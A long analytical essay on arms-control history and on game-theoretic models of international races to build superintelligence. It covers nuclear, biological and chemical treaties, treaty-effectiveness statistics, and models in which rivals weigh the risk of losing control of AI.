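No agreement has yet led every great power to give up a weapon it considered decisive, under inspection, for decades, so such cooperation would be unprecedented. But states have achieved each part of it separately, and some of these partial successes are large.

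### The nuclear agreements

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, presented the first and most ambitious proposal on 14 June 1946. He told the commission's members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead," a line that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto its own punishment. The United States would hand over its few bombs once the controls were working.

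The American Baruch Plan would have set up controls before the United States destroyed its bombs, and the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. According to *Правила Судного дня* (2026), a history of strategic stability by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow rejected the American plan as an attempt to lock in a monopoly. The Soviets would have had to open their mines and laboratories while only the Americans had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether Moscow was building a bomb. The Soviets were building one at the time, and they tested it in August 1949.

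The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. They promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today: those five, three that never joined, and North Korea, which left. No other member has withdrawn, and none has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organization. Some members did try, including Iraq, which ran a secret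 programme until 1991.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a closing statement for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime." The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failure largely to a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the drafters had removed language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection.

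The 11th NPT Review Conference's failure to agree on a closing statement may matter less than it seems. Members' legal duties don't depend on one, and the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without full agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three recent conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that such meetings should not focus on regional issues. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm than the missing statement, because a government that expects to be bombed whether or not it admits inspectors has less reason to admit them.

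Limits on the largest arsenals have fared worse. New START capped the strategic warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy. It counted every warhead on deployed long-range missiles but counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. When the six months were up, no talks were under way. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The newspaper adds that the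 two governments at least tried to replace earlier treaties when they collapsed, but this time they have not even outlined a replacement.

The world's nuclear arsenals fell from roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 today by Kristensen and Korda's count, a drop of more than 80 percent. Treaties account for part of this, and voluntary cuts at the end of the Cold War account for much of the rest. It is probably the largest reduction rivals have ever made in a weapon they valued. The United States and Russia can still destroy each other, so even these cuts did not remove the danger of catastrophe.

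### Germs and gas

The biological and chemical conventions cover similar weapons and have nearly the same members, but only the chemical one has inspectors.

The United States abandoned its germ weapons in 1969, before negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention finished. Its military considered them unreliable and had nuclear weapons anyway. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. The convention gave other members no way to inspect the plant. They could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, calls the Soviet programme the largest biological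 weapons programme ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons.

One achievement of the convention is that no government now openly defends having germ weapons. None of the main treaties in this area mentions synthetic biology, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally read international law as covering a forbidden activity whatever technology people use. Under the convention, a pathogen designed with AI is therefore as illegal as one grown in a fermenter in the 1970s, but it is no easier to find than the older one was.

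Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors watched member states destroy every declared stockpile, finishing with the last American munitions in July 2023. This took about 25 years and cost the United States alone tens of billions of dollars. Syria is the main failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, which had evidently not given up everything. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

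Inspection therefore made a difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Thousands of tonnes of nerve agent are easier to find and count than a few vials of bacteria. Armies also had less use for gas than the tonnage suggests, because soldiers can wear masks and protective suits. The US Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the country's stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature.

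### Lasers, landmines and the ozone layer

The ban on blinding lasers is one of the few cases in which states outlawed a weapon before it spread. China was offering one for export in 1995, and the United States was developing others. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser rangefinders, target markers and dazzlers. No army appears to have fielded a banned laser in the three decades since, even though the ban has no inspections. But armies gave up little, since they have many other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

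Members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines have destroyed more than 50 million of them. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined in 2012 and destroyed over a million mines that its army had counted on. In 2025, three years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine could not legally leave while at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

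The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty followed its own rules, and about 160 countries remain in it. The withdrawals show that a ban can last for years among countries that feel safe and then fail where the weapon becomes useful again. Russia never joined, so its neighbours were giving up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept.

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of success, though it covers refrigerants and aerosols rather than weapons. It has led to the phase-out of 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, and *Lessons for COP30* treats it as an exception among environmental treaties that have largely failed. Several things made it easier than arms control. Companies were finding substitutes, richer countries paid many of the poorer ones' costs, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave non-members a reason to join. Cheating also brought no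 military advantage and could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make cheap foam insulation, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a government crackdown.

### What the statistics show

A handful of famous treaties can support almost any conclusion, so larger samples are more useful. The broadest is a synthesis published in 2022, which Poirier and Hoffman, who were part of the team, summarize for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team went through about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties. To compare outcomes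 as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

One research team found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but it found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Of the four optional features the team examined in those five areas (enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency), only enforcement was associated with better results. A treaty had enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Treaties negotiated by few countries also did better than those from large UN forums. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed the comparisons by policy area and enforcement in advance,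 so the team did not choose them after seeing the results.

This evidence is too limited to show that arms control fails. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out New START and every other bilateral agreement between Washington and Moscow. Comparisons of members with non-members reveal little about a treaty that everyone has joined. A Z-statistic also depends on both the amount of data and the size of the effect, so a treaty that prevents a rare event, such as another country getting nuclear weapons, may look useless because there are few events to count. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties either have not worked or lack rigorous studies.

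The finding on enforcement is more useful, although it is a correlation, and governments that agree to penalties may have been more committed from the start. Negotiators cannot test this by experiment, but they should at least hesitate before assuming that inspections will work if failing them has no consequences.

Researchers have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) more closely. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In all of them, countries that joined because they never wanted a bomb look the same in the data as countries that wanted one but gave in to pressure from allies, or that joined under one government and regretted it under the next, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide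 it.

The best attempt to get around this problem is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They found that members had an estimated 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members. If those rates stayed constant, about 20 percent of members would start pursuing a bomb within 20 years, compared with 75 percent of non-members. Countries' secret intentions could still bias the result, but according to CSIS the bias would have to be quite large to reverse it.

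### Do states sign only easy treaties?

Many scholars in the early 1990s were optimistic about treaties because governments mostly keep them, usually without the threat of punishment. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls these scholars the "managerial" school. They thought that violations came mainly from vague treaty wording, weak administrations and unforeseen social change, and that technical help and better information would usually solve the problem.

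Downs and his co-authors compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. If a school district cuts rehearsals by three-quarters and its orchestras make no more mistakes than before, rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, if governments avoid agreements that they expect someone to break, compliance will be high however little the agreements achieve. Downs and his co-authors argued that a better measure is a treaty's "depth," the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

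Their argument for enforcement uses a repeated game. Let *g* be what a state gains by cheating for one period, and *b* what it gains in each period from mutual compliance, compared with having no treaty. If the others respond to cheating by abandoning the treaty for *k* periods, and the state values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before, it has no reason to cheat as long as

*g* ≤ (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵏ) × *b*.

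Both sides of this inequality grow as a treaty gets deeper, but in the model the temptation to cheat grows faster. For two countries with tariffs of 100 percent and *δ* set at 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment was enough to sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even the threat of ending the treaty forever could sustain a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

The model also shows why decisive weapons are especially hard to control. It assumes that the victims of cheating can still retaliate afterward. If a state could gain permanent dominance through one period of cheating, the threat of later punishment would not deter it, and other states would have to catch it before it became dominant.

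Arms control before the end of the Cold War fits the objection well. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the superpowers, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides already planned. Later treaties had no formal provision for punishment but made real cuts, including one of about 40 percent in the strategic warheads counted under START. Downs and colleagues accepted that these treaties might be counterexamples, but pointed out that the Soviet system that had built the weapons was then collapsing. They also considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the early cuts came before countries had ratified it.

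Thirty more years of evidence have weakened that last example. The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the late 1990s. Members repeatedly tightened it into a near-total ban that also covered developing countries. Downs and colleagues would expect deeper cuts to need stronger enforcement, and the protocol's trade restrictions are a form of enforcement. But in the CFC-11 case, detection and diplomatic pressure were enough, as the managerial school would have predicted.

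*Our WMD treaties are working* credits the agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with curbing the weapons' spread and use, though to different degrees. The nuclear evidence is the strongest reply to the shallow-treaty objection, since Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to compare countries equally inclined to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found a large difference between those that joined and those that didn't. The treaty also has something like enforcement, because countries that break it risk sanctions or attack. But the objection looks right for the laser ban and the American side of the biological convention, where governments mostly promised not to do what they had already decided not to do.

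### When rivals agree

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why great powers sometimes treat a danger as a threat to all humanity but usually don't. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his dissertation, which compares the failed attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the debate over AI since 2014. Sears argues that in each case agreement was possible if leaders saw the danger as a common threat to humanity, but that they put national power first if they saw it as a threat from a rival. He expects leaders to take the second view when the balance of power is unstable, when influential groups at home benefit from that view, and when leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

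Belfield questions how Sears classified his cases. He doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviets used it as cover for a vast bioweapons programme. He also suggests the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences against each other's missiles, as an excellent example of great-power cooperation. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) applies a stricter standard and concludes that every attempt to get nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a threat to all humanity has failed so far. Sears's theory proposes three causes based on only three historical cases, so it is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a tested explanation.

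The ABM Treaty also suggests that rivals need not share the same reasons for signing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament (fewer weapons), stability (less temptation for either side to strike first) and advantage (limits that hurt a rival more than oneself). Richard Nixon's administration pursued all three in negotiating the treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. This is encouraging for negotiators, because they can reach agreements with rivals who are acting out of self-interest. But an agreement that rests on advantage is in danger as soon as one side thinks the advantage has shifted.

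The successes in the table had a few causes. The superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because other countries made most of the sacrifice. They could give up chemical weapons, and the United States could give up biological weapons, because they kept nuclear weapons. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. None of these conditions held for the atomic bomb in 1946, when the United States had it, the Soviet Union was close behind, and both expected it to determine their place in the world. Governments would be in much the same position with AI that they expected to be decisive.

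The bomb also became harder to give up with time. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats its history as a warning about how a dangerous technology gets adopted and then locked in. By the 1960s the nuclear powers had built alliances, war plans and industries around the bomb. The laser ban faced no such obstacles. Early attempts at agreement can still fail, as one did in 1946, but agreement may be easier to reach before a technology is locked in.

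### Luck and restraint since 1945

Avoiding nuclear war is a greater achievement than any of these treaties, and no treaty required states to do it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

Deliberate restraint partly explains why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. Deterrence can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it explains less well why neither used nuclear weapons against countries that had none. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using a nuclear weapon. Many scholars attribute this to a taboo, a shared feeling that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable. Practical considerations also mattered, such as the shortage of suitable targets and the fear of drawing in another nuclear power.

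Restraint kept leaders from choosing nuclear war, but it doesn't explain why none started by mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some crew members' accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

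Historians disagree about how near these incidents came to disaster. Petrov's superiors would have had other evidence to consider, and the Soviet captain might have calmed down by himself. That none of the incidents led to nuclear use tells us little about how risky they were. Suppose there have been five. If each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it all five times would be 59 percent. If the risk were one in a hundred, that chance would be 95 percent. The clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower estimate, which should do little to persuade anyone who had good reasons for believing the higher one.

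Modest agreements may help most with accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, and in 1963 their governments set up a direct line. The agreement was shallow in the sense that Downs and his co-authors use, since neither side had any reason to break it, but it was still worth having because both wanted to avoid a war by mistake.

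Declarations are weaker than treaties. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Reagan and Gorbachev first issued that statement in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. The leaders of five nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on alert.

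## Why rivals build weapons that all would be safer without

Leaders can sincerely agree that a weapon makes everyone less safe and still have a good reason to build it. In the earlier example of two rivals that could each build self-targeting drones, each country does best if only it has them and worst if only its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents this ranking as numerical payoffs. The table shows one country's payoffs, which are the same for its rival.

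| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Country builds | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If its rival builds, it gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better whatever the rival does, so both countries build and each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. This situation, called the prisoner's dilemma, can arise even when neither country is foolish or aggressive. Talking doesn't solve it, because a promise to hold back doesn't change the payoffs.

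### How repetition can sustain restraint

Countries usually face this choice year after year, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. In the harshest version of this strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, a country holds back until it sees its rival build, then builds forever.

As in Downs and colleagues' model of treaties, *δ* is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*). A cheater gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

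*δ* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government that cares at least half as much about next year as about this year can therefore keep the bargain. The risk of losing power also lowers *δ*. A leader who has a 10 percent chance of losing power each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a *δ* of at most 0.9.

This assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If it takes *n* rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *δ*ⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With *n* = 3, *δ* has to be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79, and with *n* = 10, about 0.93. Inspections help mainly by making *n* smaller.

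A decisive prize for moving first undermines restraint even more than slow detection does. If T rises from 5 to 50, *δ* has to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96, even when the rival notices after one round. The leader with a *δ* of 0.9, who would have held back despite a three-round delay when T was 5, would now give in. And if the winner could keep collecting 50 forever, as it might after Bostrom's "safe first strike", no value of *δ* would be high enough.

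Repetition also doesn't guarantee restraint. A country that expects its rival to build in every round does best to build in every round too, however patient it is. And the threat of punishment works only if there is a later round to punish in. If both countries know which round will be the last, they will both cheat in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is a problem for any agreement on superintelligence between governments that expect the race to end.

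### When restraint is the best reply to restraint

Sometimes a country would be worse off building alone than if both sides held back, perhaps because the weapon endangers its owner. Suppose R = 5, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though each could leave and catch a hare alone. A country now does best to hold back if its rival does, but still does best to build if its rival builds.

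A country's best choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back yields 5*q* on average, and building yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is therefore at least as good as building when *q* is 0.5 or more. Two countries that both want a deal will still build if each sees only a 40 percent chance that the other will hold back. In a stag hunt, a treaty only has to convince each side that the other will comply, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has to leave cheaters worse off.

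A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, shows how for superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds it loses control and dooms everyone. Winning safely is worth *W*, losing to a rival costs *W*, and doom costs *D*. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A country that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is less than 0 if

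*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The game becomes a stag hunt once *p* exceeds 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. But leaders may value winning more than these ratios imply. One commenter pointed out that superintelligence could let an individual live almost forever instead of dying of old age.

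How bad it would be to lose the race affects how much trust the countries need, but not this threshold, because a country whose rival is holding back isn't about to lose. In the essay's model, holding back is better only if *q* is at least (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that puts *p* at 12 percent has to be 81 percent sure that its rival will hold back, and one that puts it at 20 percent has to be 44 percent sure. If losing is also three times as bad as winning is good, that 44 percent rises to 62. So an agreement may be possible just above the threshold, but only if each country is nearly certain that the other will hold back.

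Disagreement about the danger can prevent any agreement. Suppose one government thinks *p* is 20 percent and the other thinks it is 2 percent. The optimistic government will race whatever happens. The worried one can see this, and its best reply is to race too, since the world faces the danger either way and it might at least win. Even two worried governments may race if neither knows that the other is worried. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on "common knowledge" of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), found that cooperation could become possible once the model included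 risks that accumulate over time.

Whether rivals race also depends on the gap between them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a front-runner and a laggard that can each pause or race, and assumed that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear losing control enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the front-runner may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues think the fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters and polls, including a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That poll is weak evidence of what the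 American government will do, and no evidence of what China's will do.

### How a race erodes safety

Developers choose how carefully to build as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster.

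A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team with safety level *s* cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, where *μ* is the range of skill. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The cut also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A wider range of skill increases it, because skill then decides most races and cutting precautions improves a team's chances less.

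Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

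Knowing rivals' skill makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is barely ahead has to drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own skill. In that case the weaker teams take the most risk, and they rarely win in a large field. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

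The teams in the model run a single race and cannot respond to each other along the way, which weakens it as an argument against transparency. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's improves.

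The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't permanently keep to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing ahead. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can keep to that pace, and racing regardless of what happens is no longer a stable choice. Between these thresholds, both outcomes are stable, and the firms may end up racing even though both would do better at the safer pace. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes restraint easier.

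Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new models for a while before releasing them. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard is intermediate, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough, but when it is high, they can sustain it however long the delay is.

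The two models reach different conclusions about transparency because they deal with different kinds of information. Competitors in an unrestrained race become more reckless when they know a rival is close behind, but knowing that a rival is keeping to an agreement makes restraint possible. In practice, the same inspection may reveal both a rival's progress and its compliance.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, found that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't observe each other well, each may keep going in the hope that the other will quit first. Some AI executives talk as if they were in this position. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Musk. But these statements don't prove that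 they would stop if their rivals did, because a company that meant to race would also be glad to see its rivals slow down.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in a 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage and feared that a Chinese victory could mean lasting totalitarian rule. He also argued that an American lead would help with safety, since a country that is well ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken.

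Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. When every team knows all the teams' skill levels, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so doubling the lead doubles the precautions, up to full safety. But speeding up doesn't widen the lead if China speeds up by the same amount, and both countries then take more risk.

A lead also has to last, and the leader has to use it to improve safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this would happen. In their view, Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory, and that Washington could then pressure or disarm Beijing without unacceptable harm. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control, and that an American monopoly could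 help a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more generally that the assumptions behind racing make it self-defeating, because if superintelligence is decisive, a rival that is losing has a strong reason to attack before the race ends.

The most detailed reply is by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and revise it in three steps:

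1. They lower P from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war.
2. They lower T from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. It might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.
3. They raise R from 3 to 5, because countries that hold back could cooperate on safety and check each other's compliance, with deterrence perhaps buying extra time.

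The result is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean these numbers only as a ranking, but taking them literally shows how much depends on the third change. After the first two changes, holding back is as good as racing only if the rival is certain to hold back too, but after the third, a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back is enough. The argument therefore relies heavily on the benefits of cooperation, and countries would first have to build most of the arrangements those benefits require.

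But the revised table overstates the payoff to a country that races alone, since it too could lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered T to 2 and R stayed at 3, a 50 percent chance that the rival would hold back would be enough to justify holding back too, without any bonus for cooperation.

A better argument for racing is that people may be able to learn how to control powerful AI only by studying it, in which case slower development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a test showing a model to be dangerous is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models. And better models do little to speed up the slow parts of the work, such as passing laws and negotiating with rivals.

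The hardest case for opponents of racing is a rival that will race no matter what, because holding back then brings the worst payoff in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. Their answer is good as long as the rival hasn't decided whether to race, so the case for racing depends largely on what China is doing.

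### Are the United States and China in the same race?

American officials often talk as if an AI race had begun. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title, and the president declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organizations linked to the United States had constructed almost all of that story. Some of them probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed other facts that would be surprising in a real race: governments were investing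 fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers were still moving between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to download. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services rather than on building superintelligence first.

American policy doesn't consistently fit a race either. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware.

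There is some evidence on the other side. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is one company's plan, but American private companies also started most of the work that the US government now treats as a national race. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for two decades, although the huge data centres that train frontier models would be harder to hide.

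The United States and China are clearly competing over AI, but the evidence that both are racing to build superintelligence first is, on balance, weak. That could change quickly. Chinese officials can read American speeches about winning, and they have to plan for the possibility that the speakers mean it. If China responds with a crash programme of its own, Americans who said it would never hold back will appear to have been right.

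## How many states, companies and groups must take part

An agreement between the United States and China might end a race to build superintelligence, at least while nobody else is close behind, but it would do little to stop a small group in another country from making a pathogen. Although people call for "global" cooperation against both dangers, the number of parties that must cooperate may be two, a dozen or practically everyone, depending on how their efforts combine.

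### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good can equal the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). Economists had previously assumed that it was always the sum of all contributions.

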